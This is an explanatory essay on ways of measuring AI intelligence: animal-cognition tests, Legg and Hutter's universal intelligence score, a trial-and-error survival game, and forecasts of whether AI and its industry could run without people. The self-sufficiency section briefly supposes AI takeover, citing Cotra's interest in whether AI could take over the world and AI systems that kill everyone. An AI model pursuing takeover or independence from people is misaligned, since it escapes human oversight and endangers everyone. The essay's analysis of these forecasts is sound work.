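In the early 1900s, a German horse named Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that the horse's owner was unknowingly giving him subtle cues. When people asked Hans questions they did not know the answers to, he failed. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) retell the story in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* as a warning to AI researchers.

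A decade earlier, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had laid down a rule for such cases, now called Morgan's canon. Researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental ability if a simpler one would explain what it did. They apply the rule by adding controls, versions of a test that the animal could not pass using only the simpler ability. For example, to find out whether a rat remembers a maze or smells the food, they can spread the smell throughout the maze.

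The programs had matched the children at simple navigation, but a control of this kind suggests that they did it partly by responding to familiar colours. One of the 40 tests required the same simple trip to food as an easier test, but in an arena with oddly coloured walls, floor and ceiling. The programs' scores on the two tests differed greatly, although the colours have nothing to do with the route. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues also found weak evidence of shortcuts when they changed the positions of the character and the food. They compared each of two layouts with an earlier test, and one difference just reached statistical significance (p = 0.031) while the other just missed it (p = 0.054).

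The opposite mistake, concluding from a failed test that an animal lacks an ability, is equally easy to make. Early experiments seemed to show that dogs lack object permanence. The experimenter hid a treat in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the treat there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the treat. Later work suggested that they were watching the container instead, and several other kinds of test now indicate that dogs can keep track of hidden objects. Researchers need more tests to find out why an animal failed.

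The Animal-AI competition produced a similar case. Entries that beat the baseline overall passed an average of 31% of the tests on support and gravity, compared with the baseline's 41%. When Crosby and colleagues watched the programs, they found that many did not recognise food in the upper half of their view, probably because they had trained mostly with food on the ground. The low scores may therefore not reflect ignorance of how things fall.

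People can also set the standard too high by overrating human abilities. Children do not reliably think of bending a wire into a hook to reach something until they are about eight to ten, even though it looks like an easy test for a bird.

### Language models in the maze

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave three of the best models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the 40 tests that the children had taken. The models acted by writing short commands, such as one to turn 45 degrees. They passed some of the easiest tests and hardly any of the difficult ones, and the children did better at every level of difficulty.

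This result is hard to interpret because the children and the models had different controls. The children could react at every moment, but the models received a new picture only after each command had finished, and they could send at most 30 sets of commands. A model that turned all the way round never saw food to its side, and many attempts narrowly missed the food and overshot. A child playing under these rules would probably score lower too.

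Another early study avoided much of this problem by using multiple-choice questions. In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024) gave models a tour of a simulated building, then asked them to judge directions or pick out the right map. In other tasks they had to retrace the route or find a shortcut, a classic test for rats. The models of 2024 performed near chance on key tasks, even when they saw the surroundings from above.

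Newer models have done much better on a different set of tests. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine standard experiments with rats and mice into maps made of typed characters. The instructions did not reveal the goal, so a model had to discover it from rewards. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with an estimated 78.9% for rodents and 38% for random moves.

In the Morris water maze, a mouse swims in cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface, and on later attempts it has to remember where the platform was. In CheeseBench, a symbol on the map marks the platform. Bugaud reports that a simple route-finding program, which looks for the symbol and moves to it, succeeds every time. By Morgan's canon, a model's success here is evidence that it can read a map but little evidence of its memory for places, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model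 has overtaken the rat. Hiding the symbol would be the obvious control.

The comparison with rodents is also uncertain because the rodent figures are rough estimates from published experiments, which used different measures of success. Opus 4.7's total uses the best of three ways of drawing each maze. With the standard drawing alone, models' totals fall by about 5 to 15 points, which would put Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%, roughly level with the rodents. Opus 4.7 also found all the food in the radial maze, which tests short-term memory, but it could write itself notes between moves.

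The results of individual tests are more informative than the total score. In the shuttle box test, a rat learns that a signal means a shock is coming and crosses to the other side. Rats succeed about 70% of the time, while most of the leading models succeeded 10% to 40% of the time. A very simple learning program scored 100% on this test and zero on every maze.

### Is AI below the level of a cat?

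Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in 2024 that nobody had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. At other times he used a dog or a rat as his example. He was making at least three claims. The first is that today's methods will never produce an animal's general intelligence, however well a particular model scores, so no test of an existing model can settle it. The second is that language models lack mental abilities that cats have, including an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, planning and some reasoning. The third is that robots lack a cat's physical skill, since none can land on a shelf as a cat does.

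The part about reasoning and planning is now hard to defend, because a model that completes software tasks that take people days can plan, at least in software. The part about memory was easier to defend in 2025, when GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery.

Physical skill needs more care, because a model can do well at one part of it and badly at another. In August 2025 Anthropic asked two teams of its employees, none of them robotics experts, to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. One team had help from Claude. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a second phase in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked almost alone, while a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved the model's commands. The model took under 10 minutes on the four tasks that both teams had finished, such as connecting to the robot's camera. The team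 with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361.

Opus 4.7 then failed to fetch the ball. Its program got the robot behind the ball but could not steer the ball back, and the human teams' programs had also failed. People using the manufacturer's controller could do it after some practice, by watching the ball drift and correcting the next nudge. None of the tasks involved working out how to drive the robot's leg motors, so the experiment did not test the skills a dog uses just to stay upright.

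Writing a robot's software involves reading documentation, choosing a method and fixing errors, tasks at which language models are very good. A dog's skill lies in a rapid cycle of seeing, moving and correcting, but a good enough programmer can build that cycle into a machine. A researcher with more robotics experience did write a program that fetched the ball. *ArtifactArena* (2026) tests this ability in models by having them design both the bodies and the control software of simulated robots, which then try to push each other out of a ring. The models were remarkably good at it. Anyone who says that AI lacks an animal's bodily skill should therefore specify whether they mean the model itself or a machine it could build.

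In *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also directly controlled a simulated robot arm on wheels in a kitchen. They had to find information that was not visible at first, for example by searching in the dark with a lamp or by weighing parcels to find the odd one. The best model succeeded in 23% of attempts. The models failed more often because they stopped looking too early and acted on a guess than because they had trouble handling objects. The strongest models could perform most of the movements when they had the missing information.

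Poor visual perception may contribute. GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models, with 10.6%, in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%.

These results support LeCun's view that language models are much weaker in the physical world than in text. They do not show that the models are less capable than a cat, because a cat cannot read RoboQuest's instructions or weigh a parcel and would presumably score zero. A fair comparison would need a task that both can attempt, such as finding food in an unfamiliar house, and a robot body good enough that the result depends on the model's decisions and not on the robot's motors.

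### What the comparison leaves out

Animals' abilities vary too much by species and task for "animal level" to be a single standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives examples including kea, large parrots that draw conclusions from statistics, and jays that are fooled by magic tricks. Honeybees, with brains smaller than a grain of rice, can fly home from miles away and tell other bees where the flowers are. New Caledonian crows make tools better than most apes do, and chimpanzees can hold off eating from a bowl while an experimenter slowly adds more food. An AI system could be better than a honeybee at waiting for a reward but worse at navigation.

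Animal tests also miss most of what makes humans powerful. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees with space, quantities and objects, but were far ahead in social skills, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. Over many generations, this kind of learning has given people languages, laws, companies and engines.

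Language models learn from the written part of that inheritance. A model that cannot guide a robot to a ball can still write to a robotics firm, compare prices and describe the task. If it has access to a bank account, it can pay someone to fetch the ball.

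## Measures meant to cover every possible agent

Comparing AI with humans or animals favours whatever those species are good at. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to remove this bias with a formula that gives any agent a score, whether a person, a fly, a robot or a chess program. They condensed dozens of existing definitions of intelligence into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

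### A score for any agent

An environment, in this sense, is anything that an agent can act on and that responds with observations and rewards, such as a maze, a slot machine or a game of chess. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, and no environment pays more than 1 in total. Experimenters treat rats in much the same way, because they can't tell a rat what to do but can feed it when it does the right thing. The formula covers every environment that a computer could simulate:

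Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can print a trillion zeros, so that string has low complexity. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

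There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for defining intelligence this way.

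Suppose there are only three environments. In the first, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the agent earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time. The third is chess. The shortest programs that produce these environments are 1, 2 and 3 bits long (real ones would be far longer). One agent is a simple learner that remembers its last few moves and repeats whatever earned a reward, and the other is a chess computer like Deep Blue.

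| Environment | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess computer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Alternating pays | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.65** | **0.20** |

Legg and Hutter reach the same ranking with the full formula, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits what it has seen and picks the action with the best expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and none can calculate an exact score for any agent, because no program can find K in every case. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank. They suspect that some learning programs might score close to people, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

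### The choice of class comes back as a choice of weights

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which is set by the reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. On a machine with a built-in chess command, the program for chess is very short. If chess now needs 1 bit, alternating needs 2 and the single button needs 3, the learner's score falls to 0.31 and the chess computer's rises to 0.54, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

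Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the reference machine could change the ranking. They took some comfort from a theorem that switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. But each extra bit of K halves a weight, so a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

Hutter himself helped show how strongly the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call the score "entirely subjective". One of their proofs uses an environment that never rewards an agent whose first action matches AIXI's and gives full reward to any agent that starts differently. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent with a different first action scores at least 0.999.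 They also prove that the right choice of reference machine can bring any agent a real computer can run, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the top score.

Defenders can answer that such machines are absurd. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference to highly capable agents, which is plausible, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter describe one attempt that weighted machines by how easily they imitate one another. It failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Another approach is to require a short translation to a trusted machine, but someone must still choose that machine.

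Using a simple machine to measure complexity also biases the score toward simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine almost the whole score. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text, so a task as complex as running a company would add almost nothing to the score.

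Another reply is that the choice of machine matters less as experience accumulates. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues this for prediction, where enough data outweighs the starting assumptions. The argument is weaker for agents, because their actions affect what data they get. With a bad choice of machine, AIXI can start out assigning a probability close to 1 to the hypothesis that any departure from some routine means zero reward forever, so it never departs and never tests the hypothesis. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can ease this problem for the agent, but an examiner still has to choose the weights.

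Legg and Hutter now use the score more loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which they wrote with Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, treats it as a theoretical guide, allows for limiting the tasks to those of human interest, and concedes that the choice of machine may matter in practice. The paper's working definitions compare AI with people instead. AGI matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, while a superintelligence reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology.

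The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any single scale will have this problem, because there is no non-arbitrary way to weight all possible goals and environments. They seem to be right about overall scores. Their argument is weaker against a comparison on a stated list of tasks, because readers can see the list and disagree with it.

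### Practical descendants

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turns the formula into a working test. The software generates random programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, and uses each program as an environment. Short programs are more likely to be generated, so they get more weight. Legg and Veness also consider a reference machine modelled on the real world, so that each challenge would be as likely in the test as in life. They don't say whose life, though an octopus would need a different machine from a human.

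The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has worked on such tests since the 1990s. His C-Test grades puzzles by the complexity of the pattern instead of by how many people solve them. He and David Dowe later proposed a test for any being, including extraterrestrials. His wider programme, universal psychometrics, aims to measure separate abilities in humans, animals and machines, with tests adapted to each subject's senses and speed. In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried a simplified test of this kind on people and on Q-learning, a basic learning program that can't hold a conversation. The two scored about the same, so the test evidently missed most of what separates them.

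François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) deliberately keeps humans as the reference instead of trying to cover every possible agent. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much skill a system gains on new tasks, given its prior knowledge and amount of practice. If two programs solve 80% of a new kind of puzzle, one after ten examples and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. In Chollet's own puzzles, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns one into the other. The puzzles assume only what people know from early childhood, such as that objects hold together and can be counted. He thought that a fair comparison needs the same starting knowledge on both sides, and that only the human range of tasks gives "general" a useful meaning. The hard part is measuring practice,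 because a language model's training data may include thousands of similar puzzles.

### Natural selection as an exam

Legg and Hutter remarked that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless uses natural selection as its model. In its "Survival Game", members of a species enter a room one at a time to answer a question. Those who answer wrongly die, and the species passes if at least one member survives. The measure is X, the number of failures before the first right answer.

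X varies from question to question, so a subject's grade in the game consists of the mean of X and its variance, which measures how widely the counts spread.

| Level | Mean | Variance | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Infinite | Infinite | Hardly better than trying every answer |
| Capable | Finite | Infinite | Can find answers, but unpredictably |
| Autonomous | Finite | Finite | Finds answers reliably without supervision |

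Real failure counts are always finite, because trying every possible answer eventually produces the right one. Zhan and colleagues treat a search of that length as infinite because it is too long to carry out in practice. They then look at how quickly large failure counts become rare. If the probability of x failures falls in proportion to x^(−α), the mean is finite only when α is above 2, and the variance only when α is above 3. Questions that take 100 failures are a fiftieth as common as questions that take 10 when α = 1.7, and a thousandth as common when α = 3.

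Each AI system scored all the possible answers instead of making repeated attempts, and X was the number of answers it ranked above the right one. On handwritten digits, the simplest program was Limited, a basic neural network was Capable, and a network designed for images came close to Autonomous. There are only ten digits, so X can't exceed nine, and the term "infinite" is hard to justify here. Nearly everything else was Limited, including image recognition, web search, question answering and writing in nine languages. Product recommendation did especially badly, with α below 1. Programming and competition mathematics came closest to Capable.

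To test language, Zhan and colleagues gave a model part of a text written by a person and counted as failures the words that the model rated above the person's next word. If the person wrote "The committee rejected the plan" and the model rated "approved", "backed" and "postponed" above "rejected", that counted as three failures, even though all three words are good answers. The method assumes that the number of failures before one particular answer is proportional to the number before any right answer, which Zhan and colleagues say they have not verified. They also call the game objective and independent of species, but the right answers in its language tests come from human writing.

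The oddest result is that models did worse at primary-school sums than at competition mathematics, from which Zhan and colleagues conclude that the models can hardly add and subtract. But in the primary-school tests the models had to give the number at once, without any working. The largest Qwen2.5 model they used gets over 90% of one of these problem sets right when it writes out its steps. Perplexity can also miss ability. People are worse than even small language models at guessing the next word, so they would probably be rated Limited as well, though Zhan and colleagues tested no people.

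### The 70-year forecast

Larger models had higher values of α. Zhan and colleagues plotted α against the number of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using logarithmic scales for both, and drew a straight line through the results. They extended the line to α = 3 and assumed that the largest trainable model had a trillion parameters in early 2025 and would double in size every 18 months.

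| Task | Parameters for Autonomous Level | Years from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, law, programming | 10^18 | about 30 |
| Factual questions, patents, medical and academic papers | 10^21 | about 40 |
| General text from the internet | 10^26 | about 70 |

The chips needed just to load the largest of these models would cost 40 million times the market value of Apple.

The data cover a 144-fold range of sizes, and the forecast extends them by a further factor of about 10^15, so a small error in the slope would change the result greatly. General text would need about 3 × 10^18 parameters and 32 years if the line beyond the 72-billion-parameter model were twice as steep, or 10^41 parameters if it were half as steep. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models already fell below the line on several tasks. Their estimate of α is also uncertain, because it comes from failure counts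 between 10 and 100, while whether a mean or variance is finite depends on much larger counts, where their data are scattered.

The 70-year timetable also assumes that computing power grows only through better chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips improve about 1.5-fold, spending on them grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which together multiply effective computing power by about ten. At that rate, a 10^14-fold increase takes 14 years, or 28 if training data must grow in step with the model. Spending can't grow that fast for so long, so neither number is a sound forecast, but both show how much the timetable depends on counting only better chips.

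AI's achievements since early 2025 are a bigger problem for the forecast. According to Zhan and colleagues, a system below the Autonomous Level can hardly find solutions on its own, and AI was about 30 years from that level in mathematics and programming. In less than two years, as Genewein and colleagues report, AI has proved that a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, and has translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. It has also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, with a computer-checked proof that Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. According to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), a 23-year-old amateur used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by Paul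 Erdős, and the model supplied the main idea.

The new models probably don't need the Autonomous Level for this kind of work, though they may have reached it decades early. A model that can check its attempts with a proof checker or software tests can fail a thousand times before it succeeds. The game is more informative where each failure can do serious harm, as in driving. Zhan and colleagues are right that an average accuracy can hide a few cases in which a system is hopelessly wrong.

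### Failing and dying

A failure count is a poor measure of survival. If one bacterium in 100 million can withstand a poison, about ten in a flask of a billion will live and refill the flask. If one elephant in ten million can withstand a disease, the species will almost certainly die out, because there are only a few hundred thousand elephants. Yet the elephants would count as more intelligent in the game, because they would need only a tenth as many failures per success.

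In the original queue story, a species passed only if X was smaller than its population. Zhan and colleagues dropped this condition because researchers would disagree about the right number for tasks other than survival. Without it, the score doesn't depend on whether anyone survives. The game also leaves out inheritance. The surviving bacteria pass on their resistance, so the next dose of poison kills far fewer. The AI models in the experiments learned nothing from one question to the next.

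*ASIWorld* (2026) comes closer to testing survival by placing AI agents in a persistent simulated world. It measures how steadily an agent meets its character's bodily needs, whether it can save the character from starvation, and how well it returns to fighting after a setback. However, the character's starvation does not harm the model that controls it.

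## Survival: whether AI and its industry could keep going without people

AI models depend on people to keep their computers running. Some forecasters therefore want to judge AI by whether it could keep going without people, much as botanists consider a garden plant to have gone wild if it keeps spreading after the gardeners leave.

### If everyone vanished

In December 2024 Vitalik Buterin defined AGI as AI powerful enough to carry on civilisation by itself if all humans suddenly disappeared and it had robot bodies. In the post, which Coinlive reprinted, he admits that this would be very hard to measure. But he thinks it captures what many people feel is missing from today's AI, which is still a tool that needs constant human input. He reserves "superintelligence" for AI that people can no longer help at all, as is already the case in chess.

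Buterin's definition assumes the AI has robot bodies, so it mostly tests the AI's mind. Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI, which she set out in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, also tests the industry around it. To meet her definition, AI systems, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, must be able to keep making copies indefinitely if every human died. Suppose a model has the skills to run a power station, but the station's owners still employ human engineers. The model could pass Buterin's test and fail Cotra's, because it might have no robots on site to repair a turbine after the engineers died.

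To stay switched on, the AIs would first need robots to maintain the power supply and data centres and replace worn-out parts. The AI population could grow for a while by shrinking its programs so that more copies fitted on the same chips, but then it would need new hardware. That would mean mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, and building more data centres and power stations. In the long run, the AIs would also have to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran out, cope with heat and pollution from their own factories, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can knock out power grids.

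Counting only the robots and factories that companies have built makes the milestone depend on business decisions as well as ability. Cotra sees this as an advantage because it exposes disagreement about how soon companies would automate. She expects AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers to automate their own work quickly once AI can do it, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years. She also chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before they could run without people would soon stop working.

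### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Nobody can run Cotra's test, and we would learn little from a yes-or-no answer about progress along the way. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she asks how much an industry's output would fall if it lost its people, and how much if it lost its AI. The figures below are for an invented industry that makes 100 units a year when people and AI work together.

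| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 70 |
| Adequacy | 2 | 60 |
| Parity | 40 | 35 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 10 |

An industry reaches adequacy when its machines can produce anything by themselves. Farming has never reached this point because tractors sit idle without people, so the whole harvest would be lost. Farmers without machines would probably lose well over 90% of their harvest. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive. An industry reaches parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left, because working with them reduces output by more than they add.

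Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything needed to make and run AI, from chip factories to power stations. In 2026 she thought AI agents would probably get stuck within weeks if they replaced all human researchers, but she would not have been very surprised to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. Production would follow as companies installed AI in more places and built enough robots for it to control.

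Adequacy in production is not quite enough for survival, because machines wear out. Suppose a million servers last five years each, so 200,000 need replacing every year. If the factories could make only 20,000 a year without people, the number of servers would shrink to 100,000. To keep even that many running, the AIs would also have to repair and replace the factories, mines and power stations that supply them.

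In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She wrote that if a plague killed every human in early 2036, AI could probably keep living and growing for centuries.

### Robots, repairs and the last one per cent

Cotra defended this forecast against the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate that the magazine *Asterisk* published in June 2026. Lee thought there was less than a 10% chance that AI would stop needing humans within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

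Lee's main reason is that machines spread slowly in the physical world. Six years earlier, he wrote about a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunch on a university campus. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. Self-driving taxis took years to go from handling 99% of situations correctly to being reliable enough for passengers, and will take more years to replace most ordinary taxis. The lunch robots are a weak precedent because making AI chips is very profitable, and Lee suspects that the robots were not.

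His argument about robot bodies is better. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it. A person can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. A robot that needs a factory repair every week because an elbow motor has worn out isn't worth buying, however good its software is. Cotra thinks poor control holds today's humanoid robots back more than poor bodies do. If so, better AI would make existing robots useful, and manufacturers could then increase production along a predictable curve, as they did with solar panels.

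How much robot production must grow depends on how many robots the AIs would need. If manufacturers made 10,000 in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million in total by the end of the tenth year and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth. A need for 10 million working robots might therefore fit Cotra's forecast, but Lee has in mind 100 million to a billion.

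They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of specialists in Taiwan each know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this work before then because it is valuable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by experiment. Her reply is convincing only for jobs that AI has already done or can practise safely, because an AI population whose power is failing may not have years for trial and error.

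Lee points out that automating a chip factory saves its workers' wages but may not make it produce chips much faster. Cotra answers that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, cannot keep up with demand, so a way to run more factories without scarce experts would be very profitable. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked about the thousands of suppliers further up the supply chain, where the incentive to automate may be weaker. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of these suppliers' tasks at once, just as language models learned to write essays, answer history questions and program at about the same time.

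Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. A specialised machine bolted to the floor is cheaper than a humanoid robot, even if someone has to carry parts to it. But those people have to be where the work is, so a Chilean mine needs someone in Chile. Lee therefore thinks industry might still need tens of millions of people when AI could run everything else. This is his hardest argument to answer, because companies gain nothing from self-sufficiency itself and will keep a human as long as the human is cheaper. Cotra partly concedes the point. She thinks specialised robots could greatly reduce the number of people needed, but that replacing the last of them might take humanoid robots or something more exotic.

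Lee and Cotra would both change their minds if robotics developed differently than they expect. Lee would accept an earlier date if cheap, reliable humanoid robots multiplied quickly, even with clumsy hands, since engineers could adapt machines to them by, for example, fitting bigger knobs. Rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would confirm his view. Cotra would choose a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated or if automation did not spread through the AI supply chain. She would also like someone to count the people today's AI depends on, which she guesses is tens of millions, and track how that number changes.

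### How fast robots could multiply

A population survives only if it replaces its losses, and grows if it more than replaces them. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Davidson and Hadshar, estimates how quickly robots could double in number if AI controlled them as well as people control their own bodies and other technology stayed the same. Its two methods both give about one year.

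One calculation compares what factories are worth with what they produce. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note gives these figures in billions, evidently by mistake, but the ratio is the same). If all that output were new factories and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Paying for labour would slow this down and working day and night would speed it up, and Forethought expects the second effect to be larger. Much better management by AI might make doubling another two to four times as fast, so that it takes a year or less. The initial two-year figure is also a little too long, because if new equipment immediately starts making more equipment, the stock doubles in about 17 months.

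The other calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive per hour would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But today's price includes only a small share of the cost of the robot's factory, and building new factories very quickly would be expensive. Including these costs raises the estimate to one to two years. Replacing the designers and managers with cheap AI then lowers it to about a year. Forethought trusts this calculation less than the other, and one of its appendices ends with a looser estimate of "a few years".

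Doubling ten times multiplies a population by 1,024, so 10,000 robots would become about 10 million. Forethought compares robots with organisms and says that some bacteria double in hours and fruit flies in days under ideal conditions. The table assumes two hours for bacteria and three days for fruit flies.

| Population | Time to double | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing bacteria | 2 hours | 20 hours |
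| Fruit flies | 3 days | 30 days |
| Rats | 6 weeks | 60 weeks |
| Robots that build robots | 1 year | 10 years |
| The world's robots at their latest rate | 6 years | 60 years |

The number of robots could double ten times in less than ten years, because manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they make more of something. Based on other industries, Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Ten doublings would take just under two years if the growth rate doubles after each one, about 5.4 years if it doubles after every three, and 7.5 years if it doubles after every five.

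Extending these curves much further gives absurd results. Forethought estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people have built. At that number, the fastest learning curve would have the robot population doubling in less than a second. The curves are fitted to falling costs, so they don't account for the time it takes molten metal to cool or a truck to arrive.

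### An economy made of machines

Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a four-part series, starts from the whole economy instead of the price of a robot. Damon Binder is a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving. His data are American input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Making steel takes ore, coal and electricity, for example, and making machinery takes steel. If robots and computers do all the work and the economy reinvests everything it makes, it can grow at the highest rate g for which

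x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. Ax is the material the industries use up, Dx is the equipment they need to replace what wears out, and gBx is the new equipment they add. John von Neumann worked out how to find this maximum rate.

The equation is easy to solve for a single industry. Suppose each dollar of yearly output requires one dollar's worth of equipment, uses up 40 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents' worth of equipment. That leaves 50 cents for new equipment, so the industry grows at a continuous rate of 50% a year. Its doubling time is ln 2 divided by 0.5, or about 17 months.

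Binder adds the costs one by one. These are his results for factories that run day and night with normal stops for maintenance.

| Cost added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Goods for people to consume | 0.32 | 26 months |

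In this calculation, machinery makes up 17% of the economy's output, compared with 1% today, and construction about 20%, compared with 5%. This change would take time. According to Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, electricity and other utilities would take about four years after full automation to double their output, and about half as long to double it again. By the fourth year there could be more than 20 million robots.

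These estimates assume today's production methods, which companies chose when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes an automated economy could switch to other current or past methods. It would do without offices and build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. It might even use the methods of a 1947 steel mill, which needed more workers but less equipment per ton of steel. Under these assumptions, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

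Part 4 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how fast energy production could grow with better technology. A power system can't copy itself faster than it produces the energy needed to build the copy. Ordinary solar panels take about a year to produce that much energy, partly because manufacturers make them to last for decades. Binder designs a system with batteries, 1,000 kilometres of power lines, and panels like thin plastic sheeting that need to last only one year. It would produce the energy needed to build a copy in about ten days. Including the factories that make the system and the delays in building them raises the doubling time to at least 16 days. Across his designs, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month. The panels use a type of solar cell that companies do not yet make on a large scale. Binder also warns that robots and chips, which have longer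 supply chains, may slow growth in the rest of the economy.

In a comment posted as djbinder, Binder says he assumes that AI and robots that can do every job already exist. He also argues that chip making need not be a bottleneck, because it accounts for little of the equipment required. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which machines take over tasks gradually. Growth speeds up in their model too, but they find the acceleration "remarkably slow". Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon machines will take over the last human tasks.

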